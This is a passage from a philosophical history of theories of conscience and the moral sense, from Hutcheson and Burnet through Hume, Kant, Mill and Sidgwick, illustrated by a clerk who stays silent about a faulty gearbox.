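In the spring of 1725 the *London Journal* carried an anonymous letter praising Hutcheson's book. Aaron Garrett, the editor of Hutcheson's *An Essay on the Nature and Conduct of the Passions and Affections* (1728), says Hutcheson wrote the letter himself. Gilbert Burnet (1690–1726), a chaplain to George I, replied with objections, and by Christmas the newspaper had printed five letters from Burnet and three from Hutcheson.

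Burnet agreed that people take pleasure in virtue but asked how anyone could know that the pleasure was right. Boeker (2022), in *Hutcheson and his Critics and Opponents on the Moral Sense*, quotes his request for "some further test, some more certain rule" by which to judge his moral sense. Until he had one, he wrote, he could not enjoy the pleasures of that sense without a secret uneasiness. On Burnet's own account, as Tilley explains, people judge by reason that an act is good and then take pleasure in having judged it so. The clerk's pang would then come too late to inform her of anything. Psychologists have since run experiments on this question of timing. Burnet also wanted morality to be as certain as mathematics. A person can prove a moral claim by tracing it back through the claims that support it to a self-evident truth, but if she arrives instead at a natural affection or a moral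 sense, she is relying on something that nobody has proved.

Hutcheson gave his fullest answer in *Illustrations upon the Moral Sense*, the second part of his 1728 book. He says that all the senses mislead people at times. People misjudge the size of things, or fall ill and find that their food tastes wrong, and they correct these mistakes by reasoning. Yet nobody concludes that the ideas of size and taste come from reason. He thinks the same is true of the moral sense. A compassionate man may think it cruel to punish a child or execute a criminal, but if he works out how much good the punishment does, the same moral sense may lead him to approve of it.

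This shows that moral ideas need not come from reason just because the moral sense errs, but it does not supply Burnet's test. The compassionate man corrects only a belief about consequences. He relies on his moral sense for the assumption that the public good is worth pursuing, and he never checks that assumption against anything. Someone who thinks a stick in water is bent can check by running her hand along it, whereas the man in Hutcheson's example can only consult his moral sense again with more information.

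Hutcheson thought that the moral sense could not itself be called virtuous, just as the sense of taste cannot itself be called sweet or bitter. He imagined two people, one whose moral sense approves of benevolence and one whose moral sense approves of malice. Each would regard the other's sense as perverted. An onlooker with no moral sense could still see that the benevolent person was more likely to be happy, since the malicious one would enjoy doing things that made others hate him. The onlooker could prefer the benevolent person's sense for the same reason that he might prefer a palate that enjoys wholesome food.

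Adam Smith (1723–1790), who studied under Hutcheson at Glasgow, was not satisfied. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) he asks the reader to imagine a man who applauds loudly at a cruel and undeserved execution. Smith says we would call this man's feelings vicious and see nothing absurd in doing so. Smith is surely right, but we would be judging by our own moral sense, so this is not the independent test that Burnet wanted. Hutcheson's onlooker does apply an independent test, but he learns only which sense is more useful to its owner. A useful sense need not be accurate, just as a patient may do better for being wrongly optimistic.

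Burnet faces the same difficulty. He trusts principles that reason finds self-evident, but he would have to use reason to test them. Philip the Chancellor presumably found it self-evident that anyone who falsely claimed to be the Son of God ought to die. If the lack of an independent test disqualifies the moral sense, it also disqualifies reason. A better way to compare the two is by how well people agree when they check one another. People who add up the same column of figures nearly always reach the same total in the end. Hutcheson could say that people also agree in approving of kindness and differ mainly over what helps others, though Locke's Romans would have been a difficult case for him.

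The philosopher Catharine Trotter Cockburn (1679?–1749), who sided with reason in this dispute, objected in 1743 that the uneasiness people feel at doing wrong is a consequence of their obligation, not its foundation. People condemn themselves, she wrote, because they judge that they have broken an obligation. She is right that the pang does not make the clerk's silence wrong, but just as smoke is evidence of fire, the pang can still be evidence that the silence is wrong.

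### Exciting and justifying reasons

Burnet was a follower of Samuel Clarke (1675–1729), who held that eternal relations between things make some acts fitting and others unfitting. Clarke thought these relations as evident as the fact that one number is larger than another. Rationalists like Clarke said that a good act agrees with reason, and Hutcheson asked what they meant. He argued that they could not mean merely that there are true propositions about the act, since there are as many truths about villainy as about heroism. For example, it is true that respect for property encourages industry, and equally true that robbery discourages it.

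Hutcheson thought that if they meant there are reasons for the act, they had confused two kinds of reason. An *exciting reason* is a truth about an act that moves someone to do it. For example, a lover of luxury pursues wealth because it will buy him pleasures. A *justifying reason* is a truth about an act that leads people to approve of it. For example, they approve of risking one's life in a just war because doing so shows public spirit. The two can differ, since people often do things they disapprove of and don't do things they approve of.

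Hutcheson argues that every exciting reason, meaning a reason that moves someone to act, depends on a desire. The lover of luxury can say why he wants wealth, but not why he wants pleasure. He may have an instinct to seek his own happiness, but the instinct itself moves him, not the proposition that he has it, just as rhubarb itself strengthens the stomach, not the proposition that it does so. A benevolent man can likewise say that he risks his life to serve his country, and that he serves it because it is a valuable part of mankind, but he has no reason for wanting mankind to be happy. Telling an indifferent man that the happiness of a hundred people is a greater sum than the happiness of one would not move him either, just as knowing that a hundred stones are more than one does not lead anyone to pile them up unless he wants a heap.

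He then makes a parallel argument about approval. If someone approves of serving the public because God wills it, Hutcheson asks why she approves of going along with God. If she answers that God is her benefactor, he asks why she approves of going along with benefactors. She might say instead that it is best for everyone to be happy. If "best" means morally best, she has explained nothing, and if it means that this is the happiest state for everyone, she has not said why she approves of everyone's happiness. Hutcheson thinks that in the end she can give no more reason for her approval than for liking a fruit.

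These questions show that justification has to end somewhere, as Aquinas had also held, but not that it ends in a sense. Clarke could say that it ends in a truth that people simply see, such as that it is fitting to promote the general good. According to Boeker, Hutcheson replies by asking what an ultimate end could be fit *for*. If "fit" stands for a simple idea, he says, people must have got the idea from a sense. Here he assumes that reason can only compare the simple ideas that the senses supply and cannot supply any itself, which a rationalist should deny.

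Hutcheson separated approval from motivation, but Tilley points out that he never satisfactorily explained how approval, which in his theory is a sensation and not a desire, could lead anyone to act. The clerk's moral sense may condemn her silence, but kindness towards the customer makes her speak. This is nearly the reverse of the motive view, because the moral sense judges and other parts of the mind motivate. Scholars still disagree about whether these judgments amount to knowledge. According to David Fate Norton, Hutcheson believed that the moral sense perceives real moral qualities, whereas William Frankena denies that Hutcheson thought moral approval could be true or false.

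### Hume's argument from motivation

David Hume (1711–1776) used the claim that reason cannot move anyone to reach a conclusion about where morality comes from. He sets out the argument in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, which opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740):

1. Morals influence people's passions and actions.
2. Reason alone never does.
3. Therefore the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

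Hume appeals to common experience to support the first premise. People often do something because they think it is their duty, or refrain from doing it because they think it is unjust, and teaching morality would be pointless if it had no influence on them.

Hume starts his support for the second premise with the claim that the role of reason is to discover whether something is true or false. A passion or an action cannot be true or false, because it does not represent anything, so it cannot conflict with reason. Reason can affect what people do only indirectly, by showing them that something they would want exists or how to get it. Hume gives the example of a man who sees a fruit in the distance, wrongly believes that it is delicious, and chooses the wrong way of reaching it. The man has made both of the mistakes possible in reasoning about conduct, but nobody would think him wicked. Hume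 concludes that immorality does not consist in such mistakes. He also denies that it consists in a mistake about what is right, because there must already be a right and wrong for the mistake to be about.

Hume also attacks Clarke's appeal to relations. If killing a parent were wrong because of some relation that reason can detect, he argues, the same relation would be wrong wherever it occurred. A sapling that outgrows and kills the oak it grew from has the same relation to the oak as a murderer has to his parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume considers the objection that the murderer has a will, and replies that the will only causes the relation and does not change it. This reply is weak, because intending the death of someone who gave you life looks like a relation between a mind and another person, which no tree can have.

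Hume's main argument depends on what its first premise means. If it means that people who judge something wrong tend to avoid it, then experience supports it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The clerk might discover by reason that her silence is wrong, and a standing desire to do right might then move her to speak, just as learning that there is fruit on a tree moves someone who is hungry. To rule this out, Hume needs the premise to mean that moral judgements move people without any further desire. That claim is a form of internalism. Common experience does not establish it, and a single amoralist would refute it.

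Hume concluded that people feel moral distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he derived them from the approval and disapproval of spectators who contemplate a character or an action, though scholars dispute exactly what he meant. In March 1740 he sent Hutcheson a passage comparing virtue and vice to sounds and colours, which the philosophers of his day took to be perceptions in the mind and not qualities in objects, and asked, "Is not this laid a little too strong?" (letter printed in a modern volume with Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, 2007). If moral qualities are only perceptions, the clerk's pang seemingly cannot reveal a wrongness that was there before anyone felt it. But people can mistake colours, for example when choosing a coat by lamplight, and Hume thought they could make similar mistakes about virtue.

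### The premise that Price and Reid deny

Hume wrote that the only way to escape his conclusion was to deny that reason is inactive. Richard Price (1723–1791), a Welsh minister and philosopher, denied it in *A Review of the Principal Questions in Morals* (1758). He thought that someone who sees that she ought to do something already has a motive to do it and needs no separate desire. He therefore accepted Hume's first premise and rejected the second. He also rejected Hutcheson's assumption that all simple ideas come from the senses. He argued that the understanding itself supplies some of them, including the ideas of right and wrong. On his view, a person can see that gratuitous cruelty is wrong in much the same way that she sees that two things equal to a third are equal to each other.

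Thomas Reid (1710–1796), who succeeded Smith as professor at Glasgow, rejected the same premise in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), but for a different reason. He thought Hume took too narrow a view of reason. In Reid's view, people use reason to judge what is worth pursuing as well as how to get it. He held that only a creature with reason could form the idea of its duty, or of its good on the whole, and act on it. He also complained that Hume called every principle of action a passion, which makes it trivially true that passions always govern us.

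It is hard to see what observation would settle this dispute, because both accounts fit the same actions and feelings. If a woman returns a lost wallet because she thinks she ought to, and notices no desire to return it, Price would say that the thought moved her, while Hume would say that she was moved by a calm desire too gentle for her to notice.

Reid kept the expression "moral sense" but denied that a sense provides only feelings. Someone who looks at a coat judges that it is there, and someone who witnesses a betrayal judges that it is wrong and has a feeling that accompanies the judgement. Reid also had a better answer to Burnet than Hutcheson did. Like Coady, he compared the moral faculty with eyesight and memory, but he concluded that people may trust all three without first proving them reliable. They may do so only until they have reason to doubt them, however, and deep moral disagreement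 is a reason to doubt the moral faculty. Reid thought that this faculty matures slowly and that a bad education can damage it, but people who disagree about right and wrong will probably also disagree about which of them had the bad education.

### Whether corrected feelings are knowledge

Raw feelings are too variable to serve as moral judgements. Hume observed in the *Treatise* that a man may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant than towards Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history books, without thinking the servant is the better man. Hume's explanation was that people judge character from a *general point of view*. They set aside their own interests and their distance from the person, and consider how his character affects those who deal with him. Hume compared this to the way people allow for distance when judging the size of an object. He admitted that feelings do not always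 change to match the corrected judgement, so the man may still feel more for his servant while correctly saying that Brutus deserved more admiration.

Smith made the correction part of his account of conscience. He argued that a spectator approves of someone's anger or grief when she imagines herself in that person's place and finds that she would feel the same. To judge his own conduct, a person has to imagine how it would look to an *impartial spectator*, who knows the facts and has no stake in them. Smith illustrated the need for this with a man who hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China. The man is sorry but sleeps soundly, although he would lie awake all night if he were to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of letting all those people die to save the finger. His compassion is evidently too weak to explain this horror, which Smith attributed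 to his seeing, from the spectator's position, that he is only one person among many.

These corrections give people something to be right or wrong about. The clerk may feel untroubled by the sale because she is thinking of her commission, then disapprove when she imagines it as a stranger would see it. Her first feeling was mistaken by a standard that did not depend on how she felt at the time. If moral facts are facts about what people would feel from the corrected position, then feelings from that position are good evidence of them, and the source view is true. But the clerk would be discovering a fact about human responses, and Price would say that she had still not discovered whether those responses were right.

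Even so, moral judgment depends on much besides feeling. Hume's reader judges Brutus more admirable while feeling more for his own servant, so he must be relying on an inferred belief about how he would feel if he were closer to Brutus. He also has to accept that the corrected position is the one to judge from. One reason Hume gives for adopting it is that people would otherwise constantly contradict one another when they talked about character. That is a good reason to want a shared standard, but many different standards would produce agreement if everyone adopted them.

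Impartiality, like Butler's question, removes the errors that come from having something to gain, but not the prejudices that a whole society shares. Smith himself said that long custom had made the exposure of infants so familiar in ancient Greece that even philosophers defended it. An Athenian who imagined how an impartial fellow citizen would regard the practice would have expected him to approve. Smith could reply that a true impartial spectator would be free of Athenian prejudices as well as self-interest. But an Athenian would have had to know which of his convictions were prejudices before he could imagine such a spectator. Jeremy Bentham soon dismissed all appeals to a moral sense as ways of passing off a writer's own feelings as a standard for everyone.

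## 1762 to 1870: conscience as judge of oneself and as sanction

### Rousseau's two accounts

Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) thought that people could see past the prejudices of their society because everyone has the same conscience underneath them. In *Emile* (1762), a treatise on education in the form of a story, a fictional priest from Savoy presents Rousseau's fullest account of conscience. The priest says that reason often deceives us but conscience never does. He holds that conscience is to the soul what instinct is to the body, and that a person need only consult himself to know how to act, because whatever he feels to be right is right. The sceptic Montaigne had collected strange customs to show that people disagree about justice, as Locke did later. The priest replies that a few doubtful travellers' tales count for little against the agreement of all nations. He challenges Montaigne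 to name a country where it is a crime to keep a promise or to be merciful and generous.

The challenge is fair, but it supports only very general principles. The Romans who left infants to die also admired mercy. If conscience never misled people, those Romans should have known that infants deserved mercy too.

*Emile* also contains a different account. In the first book, Rousseau says that reason alone teaches us to know good and evil, and that conscience makes us love good and hate evil. A small child who picks up a bird as he would a stone, and strangles it, does not know what he is doing, so his act is neither moral nor immoral. The priest agrees, saying that God gave him "conscience that I may love the right, reason that I may perceive it". He thinks people are born without knowledge of what is good, but with a disposition to love it once they perceive it through reason.

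This second account is a motive view, and it fits badly with the first. If reason judges what is good and is often wrong, conscience will often make people love the wrong things. Even if conscience always made people love what reason judges to be good, that would not make it a good guide.

The priest suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts when he says that our ideas come from outside us but that we weigh them by our feelings. On this reading, the clerk knows by reason that her silence will leave the customer with an unexpected repair bill, and she knows by feeling that this is bad, which is close to Hutcheson's moral sense. Rousseau also describes a crying baby who went silent and turned blue with rage when his nurse hit him. He says this would have convinced him, if he had doubted it, that people have an innate sense of justice. He is sure that a drop of boiling liquid falling on the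 child's hand by accident would have hurt him less than this slight but deliberate blow. This is only a guess, and a baby might be furious at a blow without any notion that it was unjust. But if Rousseau is right, the child had a feeling about injustice before reason could have taught him anything, which supports the source view.

*Emile* also describes how a tutor raises a boy. *The Divine Instinct?* (2006) traces how Emile's conscience develops as his self-love turns into gratitude and then, with the help of religion, rhetoric and imagination, into a sense of duty. If conscience depends this much on a tutor, one with worse aims might produce a worse conscience. The priest admits that fanaticism can imitate the voice of conscience and inspire crimes in its name. Like Wang Yangming, he does not explain how a sincere fanatic could tell this imitation from real conscience.

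### Kant's inner court

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) agreed that conscience never errs, but he thought it judged something much narrower than right and wrong. In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he first rejects the idea that feelings inform us about morality. A sense perceives objects, he says, whereas moral feeling is only the pleasure or displeasure we take in our acts agreeing or disagreeing with duty. It "supplies no knowledge", so he says people should not call it a moral sense. He adds that a moral feeling can only follow the thought of the moral law. If the clerk's tightness came before any thought of duty, it would not be a moral feeling. The clerk could not tell by introspection whether the feeling or the thought came first, but Kant settles the order by how he classifies moral feeling.

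Kant describes conscience as a court inside each person, in which practical reason reminds her of her duty and acquits or condemns her. But the understanding judges whether an act is right, and it can err. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Pure Reason*, Kant says that conscience judges whether the person has examined the act with proper care.

On this account, the clerk uses her understanding to decide whether it is wrong to keep quiet about the gearbox, and her conscience to judge whether she has honestly considered the matter or has let her manager's instructions settle it for her. This seems a good description of many pangs of conscience. It also means she can learn something about herself from the pang. She may discover that she has not thought enough about the sale, but not what she would conclude if she did.

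Kant had not always held this view. Knappik and Mayr (2019), in *An Erring Conscience is an Absurdity*, point out that in his earlier lectures conscience judges acts and can be mistaken. They argue that around 1790 he confined it to judging a person's own moral judgements. Most interpreters think that in his later work it judges acts as well, and some passages about the inner court support this reading. If it is right, it is hard to see how conscience could always be infallible, since people misremember their acts and deceive themselves about them.

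Kant defends the infallibility of conscience in several ways. In an essay of 1791, he says a person can be wrong in believing he is right, but not about whether he believes it. He also says that if conscience could err, we could never be certain we had acted rightly, because even the final judge might be mistaken. Aquinas had argued similarly that synderesis must be infallible. The same answer applies to both arguments, since perhaps nobody can be certain. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says a person cannot be mistaken about whether he has submitted an act to his practical reason, because if he were, he would have made no practical judgement. In his book on religion, conscience has to judge whether a person examined the act diligently.

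Knappik and Mayr distinguish whether someone has judged an act from whether he has examined it diligently. The clerk can probably tell whether she has formed an opinion about her silence. She will find it much harder to tell whether she formed it carefully, because people do not usually notice what they have overlooked. With a commission at stake, she may stop thinking as soon as she finds an excuse and later sincerely remember having thought it through. Kant's claim is therefore least plausible in the cases where it would be most useful. Knappik and Mayr defend one version of the claim but conclude that Kant applied it too widely.

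In *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, Kahn argues that the claim does not bear on the problem of moral knowledge. That seems right, because someone whose conscience acquits her knows at most that she has done her best to find out what is right. Kant thinks nothing more can be required of her to be free of guilt, but he also says she has a duty to enlighten her understanding, which would be unnecessary if conscience supplied the answers.

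### The inquisitor

In his book on religion, Kant gives the example of an inquisitor who has to decide whether to condemn a heretic, otherwise a good citizen, to death. The inquisitor firmly believes that God permits, and perhaps commands, the killing of unbelievers. Aquinas could say that such a man has a mistaken conscience and must follow it for as long as the mistake lasts. (Aquinas would not have thought him mistaken in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Aquinas defended the violent persecution of heretics on the ground that they might lead many ordinary people to damnation.) But Kant thinks that an inquisitor who condemns the heretic acts without conscience.

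Kant argues from the principle that nobody should do anything that may be wrong. The inquisitor must therefore be certain that the execution is not wrong, and thinking it probably right is not enough. Kant takes it as certain that killing a man for his religious faith is wrong unless God has ordered it in some extraordinary way. But the inquisitor has learned of God's supposed order from documents that people wrote and interpreted. Even if the order seemed to come directly from God, as the order to Abraham to kill his son did, it might be a mistake. The inquisitor therefore cannot be certain, and he acts against conscience by taking the risk.

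The argument exposes a real fault in the inquisitor, because sincerity is a poor excuse for killing on doubtful evidence. But a principle that forbids any act that might be wrong is too strict, because it forbids every option when all of them might be wrong. The inquisitor believes that sparing the heretic may cause other people to be damned, so he risks doing wrong whatever he does. A surgeon who can save only one of two patients may be in the same position. A more modest principle would be that the more harm an act will do if people are mistaken, the better the evidence they need for it. The inquisitor still violates that principle, at least if his evidence about damnation is no better than his evidence about God's orders.

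Kant also relies on the certainty that killing a man for his faith is ordinarily wrong. This is a judgement about what is right, so by his own account it comes from the understanding, which can err. Many of the inquisitor's contemporaries did not share it. To show that the inquisitor did not examine the matter properly, Kant has to assume the conclusion a proper examination would have reached.

Kant expected that even the boldest teacher of a faith would tremble if asked to vouch for its dogmas before God, at the risk of losing everything he valued. No doubt many would, but some might not. Kant says that people who seem to have no conscience do have one but pay no attention to it, and he could say the same of a calm inquisitor. Like Wang's defence of liangzhi, this reply protects the theory without showing that it is true.

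### Fichte's feeling of certainty

If the clerk has to check whether she has examined the sale carefully, she may wonder whether she has checked carefully enough, and so on without end. Kant saw a related problem in the idea of a duty to act conscientiously. He denied that anyone has such a duty, because it would require a second conscience to watch over the first.

J. G. Fichte (1762–1814), starting from Kant's philosophy, proposed to end the series with a feeling. Ware (2017) explains the proposal in *Fichte on Conscience*. Fichte thinks that exactly one of the many acts possible in each situation is a person's duty. A basic drive towards freedom and independence moves her to search for it, using her judgement. When she finds the act that the drive requires, she feels harmony. This feeling assures her that she is convinced, so she does not need to judge whether she is. In his *System of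 Ethics* (1798), Fichte says that whatever this inner feeling confirms is a duty, and that the feeling never errs as long as we heed it.

Many scholars take him to mean that the feeling determines our duty. G. W. F. Hegel read him this way and objected that a person could then give duty any content he pleased. The objection is strong. Suppose the clerk feels certain that she must tell the customer about the gearbox, and her manager feels certain that he would have to keep quiet in her place. If certainty makes something a duty, each of them is right about their own duty, and the clerk would have had the opposite duty if she had felt certain of that instead.

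Ware thinks that Fichte gave the feeling a smaller role: judgement discovers the duty, and the feeling shows only that the person is really convinced of it. He can cite Fichte's statement that conscience provides certainty but not the material of duty, and Fichte quoted Kant's remarks on conscience with approval. This reading answers Hegel, but it also means that a person can have the feeling when her judgement is wrong, as the inquisitor might. Kant could at least tell the inquisitor that he was not entitled to be certain. If certainty is the final test, it is harder to see how Fichte could fault him.

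Fichte also held that people have an absolute duty to test every command by their own conscience. This sensibly prevents the clerk from using her manager's orders as an excuse, but it would apparently also prevent her from relying on an honest colleague who, she has good reason to believe, understands the trade better than she does.

### Bentham's charge and Whewell's answer

Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), an English philosopher and legal reformer, thought nearly all moralists did what Hegel accused Fichte of doing. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he describes a "principle of sympathy and antipathy". People who follow it approve or condemn acts because they feel inclined to, and treat that feeling as a sufficient reason. One writer appeals to a moral sense, and others to common sense, the understanding, the fitness of things or the law of nature. Bentham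 thinks they are all avoiding the need to appeal to a standard outside themselves. His charge therefore covers Clarke and Price, who relied on reason, as well as Hutcheson.

Bentham poses a dilemma for the principle that feelings are the standard of right and wrong. If one man's feelings are to be the standard for everyone, his principle is despotic. If each person's feelings are the standard for that person, there are as many standards as there are people. In either case, Bentham says, the principle gives bad guidance on punishment, since under it, legislators would punish most severely whatever they hate most.

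But the dilemma works only against someone who thinks her disapproval makes an act wrong. Someone who treats her disapproval, like the clerk's pang, only as evidence that the act is wrong can accept a single standard of right and wrong and admit that her feelings sometimes mislead her about it.

Bentham can still ask how she would find out that they had. His own test is how much pleasure and pain an act produces. Its advantage is that two legislators who disagree about flogging can look for evidence of whether it deters crime. If each only reported his feelings, they would soon have nothing left to say. But this advantage does not show that pleasure and pain are what matter, and Bentham conceded that he could not prove it because, he wrote, a chain of proofs has to start somewhere. He was therefore no better able than Hutcheson to provide the kind of test that Burnet had wanted.

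William Whewell (1794–1866), a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, proposed a theory of conscience that avoids Bentham's dilemma. In *The Elements of Morality* (1845) he argues that conscience has authority only because it represents a supreme law that is the same for everyone. It is not a personal standard, as an appetite might be. People understand the supreme law through moral ideas such as benevolence, justice and truth. Conscience is subordinate to this law and can misrepresent it, so a person must keep educating her conscience and can never say that the work is finished. She always does wrong if she goes against her conscience, but she can also do wrong by following it.

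Whewell gives conscience much the same role as Aquinas did, without claiming that anyone's knowledge of the supreme law is complete. He thought that moral ideas become clearer over time, much as the basic ideas of a science do. This helps explain how a decent Roman could fail to see that abandoning infants was wrong. But a clearer idea is an improvement only if it is also truer, which astronomers can check by comparing their ideas with the positions of planets. In an essay of 1852, John Stuart Mill accused moralists like Whewell of turning opinion and habit into an authority, and argued that morality could progress only if it was judged by an external standard. Whewell's theory does allow people to correct their consciences, but only by consulting other convictions that their upbringing may also have shaped.

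### Mill's internal sanction

*Utilitarianism* (1861), by Mill (1806–1873), defends the theory that acts are right in proportion to how much they promote happiness. In the first chapter, Mill considers whether a natural moral faculty could make such a theory unnecessary. He answers that even if people have such a faculty, it does not inform them about particular acts as their eyes inform them about the objects in front of them. He says that every believer in a moral faculty who deserves to be called a thinker now accepts this, and holds that the faculty supplies general principles that people have to apply to cases. He therefore thinks that those who find moral principles self-evident and those who derive them from experience agree about how people judge a particular act, but disagree about how people know the principles. He complains that the first group seldom lists its principles and hardly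 ever reduces them to one.

Whewell fits this description, but Butler's plain, honest man does not, because he asks only whether what he is about to do is right. Mill mostly reports a consensus here and does not prove that people never see directly that an act is wrong. A general principle may explain why the clerk's silence is wrong even if she did not infer her verdict from it.

In the third chapter, Mill asks what moves people to obey moral rules, and he calls such motives *sanctions*. The external sanctions include the hope of favour and the fear of displeasure from other people or from God, and any sympathy or love we feel for them. The internal sanction is a pain, more or less intense, that we feel when we violate a duty. When this pain is disinterested and attached to the pure idea of duty, Mill says, it is the essence of conscience. In real life it is mixed with other things, including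 sympathy, fear, religious feeling, childhood memories and the desire for other people's esteem. A person has to break through this mass of feeling to do what she thinks wrong, and she will probably feel it afterwards as remorse.

This is the classic form of the motive view. The clerk already believes that it is wrong to deceive people for gain, and the tightness in her chest is part of what she would have to overcome to do it. Mill uses the account to answer people who doubted that utilitarianism could bind anyone. He argues that every moral theory depends on this feeling for its force, and that nothing prevents people from attaching it to the general happiness.

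Some philosophers thought people would obey duty more reliably if they believed it to be an objective fact, independent of their feelings. Mill replies that hardly anyone believes in objective duty more firmly than people believe in God, and that belief in God influences conduct only through religious feeling and in proportion to the strength of that feeling. That may be true, but beliefs can affect how strong a feeling is. If the clerk came to think her guilt was only a leftover from Sunday school, she might stop minding it.

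Mill believes that people acquire the feeling of duty, but that it is natural to them in the way that speaking and farming are. He adds that early training and external sanctions can attach the authority of conscience to almost anything, however absurd or harmful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery and then feels guilty, because he grew up believing that helping a slave escape is robbing the owner. He sympathizes with Jim, but he believes his conscience is right and blames himself.

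### What follows if education can shape conscience

How informative the feeling of conscience is about right and wrong depends on what people have actually attached it to, and why. Even if education could have attached the feeling to anything, it does not follow that the feeling gives no information about right and wrong. Mill does not draw that conclusion in this chapter, but the motive view needs one like it.

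Suppose that 40 of 100 kinds of act are wrong, and that two towns each bring up their children to feel guilty about 42 of the 100. In the first town, the elders chose the 42 after watching for generations to see which acts cause injuries and quarrels, and 30 of their choices really are wrong. In the second, the elders drew the 42 by lot, so about 17 are wrong. The children in both towns could have learned to feel guilty about anything, but in the first town a pang of guilt raises the chance that an act is wrong from 40 per cent to about 71, while in the second the chance stays at about 40.

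Mill had good reason to accept this. In an 1838 essay on Bentham, he said that the phrases Bentham mocked, such as "moral sense", contained the unanalysed experience of the whole human race. In *Utilitarianism* he argued that people have had all of history to learn what acts tend to do, and that ordinary moral rules record what they have learned. Someone whose conscience was trained on those rules could learn from it something she had never worked out for herself. In the first town, however, the elders learned which acts were wrong by observation, and the children's consciences only passed that knowledge on. Conscience would then be like a reliable teacher, a source of moral knowledge for the child but not for the human race. This does not establish the source view, which requires knowledge that nobody first reached by other means.

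Education's ability to shape conscience does count against trusting a conviction because of how it feels. Guilt may feel the same in both towns. Huck had no inner sign that his guilt came from a slave-owning society and not from a moral truth. This is a serious problem for Rousseau's priest, and also for Fichte if he takes a feeling of certainty to show that a judgement is correct.

Mill also mentions a limit on what education can do. He thinks that wholly artificial moral associations gradually dissolve as people analyse them, and that the feeling of duty towards the general happiness would too if it did not rest on a natural desire to live in unity with others. This suggests testing whether a pang of conscience survives once a person understands where it came from. Huck's guilt might not, but his sympathy for Jim probably would. The test is useful, but it mainly identifies feelings with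 deep roots in human nature. Favouring one's own family probably has deep roots too, and it is not always right. Henry Sidgwick later proposed stricter tests for principles that seem self-evident.

Mill could not easily reject moral feelings as evidence altogether. He accepts that nobody can prove in the ordinary way that something is good as an ultimate end, and in his fourth chapter he argues that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He would then have to explain why feelings of approval are not evidence of what is right. He could not answer simply that education shapes approval, because he thinks association shapes desire too. He says, for example, that people first want money for what it buys and then come to want it for itself.

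### Newman on the voice of command

John Henry Newman thought Mill's kind of theory left out part of the experience of conscience. In his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he distinguishes the moral sense, which judges that an act is wrong, from the sense of duty, which forbids it as a "magisterial dictate". He says a person might stop feeling obliged to avoid dishonesty but still find it repugnant, or stop finding it repugnant but still feel that it was forbidden.

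Newman allows that the moral sense can be wrong about particular acts, but he does not think these mistakes undermine the testimony of conscience that there is a right and a wrong. He also compares conscience with taste. Someone who has offended against his own taste is not afraid of anyone, whereas a man with a guilty conscience may feel ashamed and frightened even though nobody saw what he did. Newman infers that the man is answerable to someone, namely God.

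The comparison is partly right, since guilt does often feel like having let someone down. But Mill's account can explain this without God. He lists memories of childhood and religious teaching among the ingredients of conscience, and a man whose parents used to scold him for lying might well feel reproached when he lies in an empty house. Broad's fear of ghosts is similar, because it feels like fear of someone even when nobody is there.

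Newman's examples also fit awkwardly with his statement that the act of conscience is indivisible. If the repugnance can survive without the sense of being forbidden, then a person can judge an act without feeling commanded, which is all the separation the motive view needs. Newman could answer that judgement and command separate only when a conscience is damaged, and that in the clerk's case they are a single response. But even if they are, the commanding tone does not make the judgement more likely to be true, since Huck's conscience commanded him in the same tone to give Jim up.

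## 1874 to 1950: principles known by intuition, verdicts only judged

### Three kinds of intuitionism

Huck could not tell from the force of his guilt whether to trust it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick looked for better ways to tell which moral convictions deserve trust. Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher and utilitarian, thought that even utilitarians have to know some moral truths without inferring them. The view that people have such knowledge is called *intuitionism*, and he distinguished three kinds of it by how general the truths are.

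*Perceptional* intuitionists think people can see whether a particular act is right without consulting a rule. Sidgwick says this is what we usually mean when we tell someone to trust his conscience. Butler's plain, honest man judges this way. A philosopher might collect many such verdicts and generalise from them, but nobody would need these generalisations in practice.

*Dogmatic* intuitionists think people can see that general rules, such as the rule against lying, are true. Conscience then judges each act by applying a rule, as a court applies a law. Philosophers can help by making the rules precise. Sidgwick does not count people who get their rules from a priest, a sacred book or their neighbours as intuitionists, because they have not seen for themselves that the rules are true.

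*Philosophical* intuitionists accept most of the ordinary rules but want to know why they hold. They look for a few deeper principles from which the rules would follow.

On the first view, the clerk sees that this silence is wrong. On the second, she sees that it is wrong to deceive people for gain, and on the third she might see only that her own small gain does not justify someone else's greater loss. The second and third are application views that, like Aquinas's, rely on intuition for their principles. When Sidgwick calls a judgement "intuitive", he means only that its truth seems to be known immediately. He thinks people often mistake impulses, hasty inferences and familiar opinions for intuitions.

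### Why verdicts on single acts are a poor foundation

Sidgwick thinks few reflective people are satisfied with their verdicts on single acts. The verdicts do not always seem certain, and sometimes a person sincerely asks what is right and sees no answer. The same conduct may look different to her at different times, although she has learned nothing important about it. People who seem equally competent to judge also contradict one another. He later adds that real situations are complicated, and that self-interest and habitual sympathies can disturb anyone's judgement of them.

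Changes of mind limit how reliable such verdicts can be. Suppose the clerk considers the same 100 sales in March and again in June, and reverses her verdict on 20 of them without learning anything new. She was wrong once about each of the 20, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts were wrong and at most 90 per cent were right. The same calculation works for two people who disagree. It gives only an upper limit, because a verdict that never changes can also be wrong, like Huck's belief that it was wrong to help a slave escape.

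Sidgwick relies on what thoughtful people notice about their own judgements. He does not measure any of this himself, but psychologists have since tried to. His remedy is general rules, which leave out most of the complications. That is not always an improvement, since a complication may be what makes an act right. Under a rule against keeping quiet about faults, the clerk would be wrong even if the customer already knew about the gearbox. People also disagree about rules, so Sidgwick needed a way to tell which rules anyone really knows.

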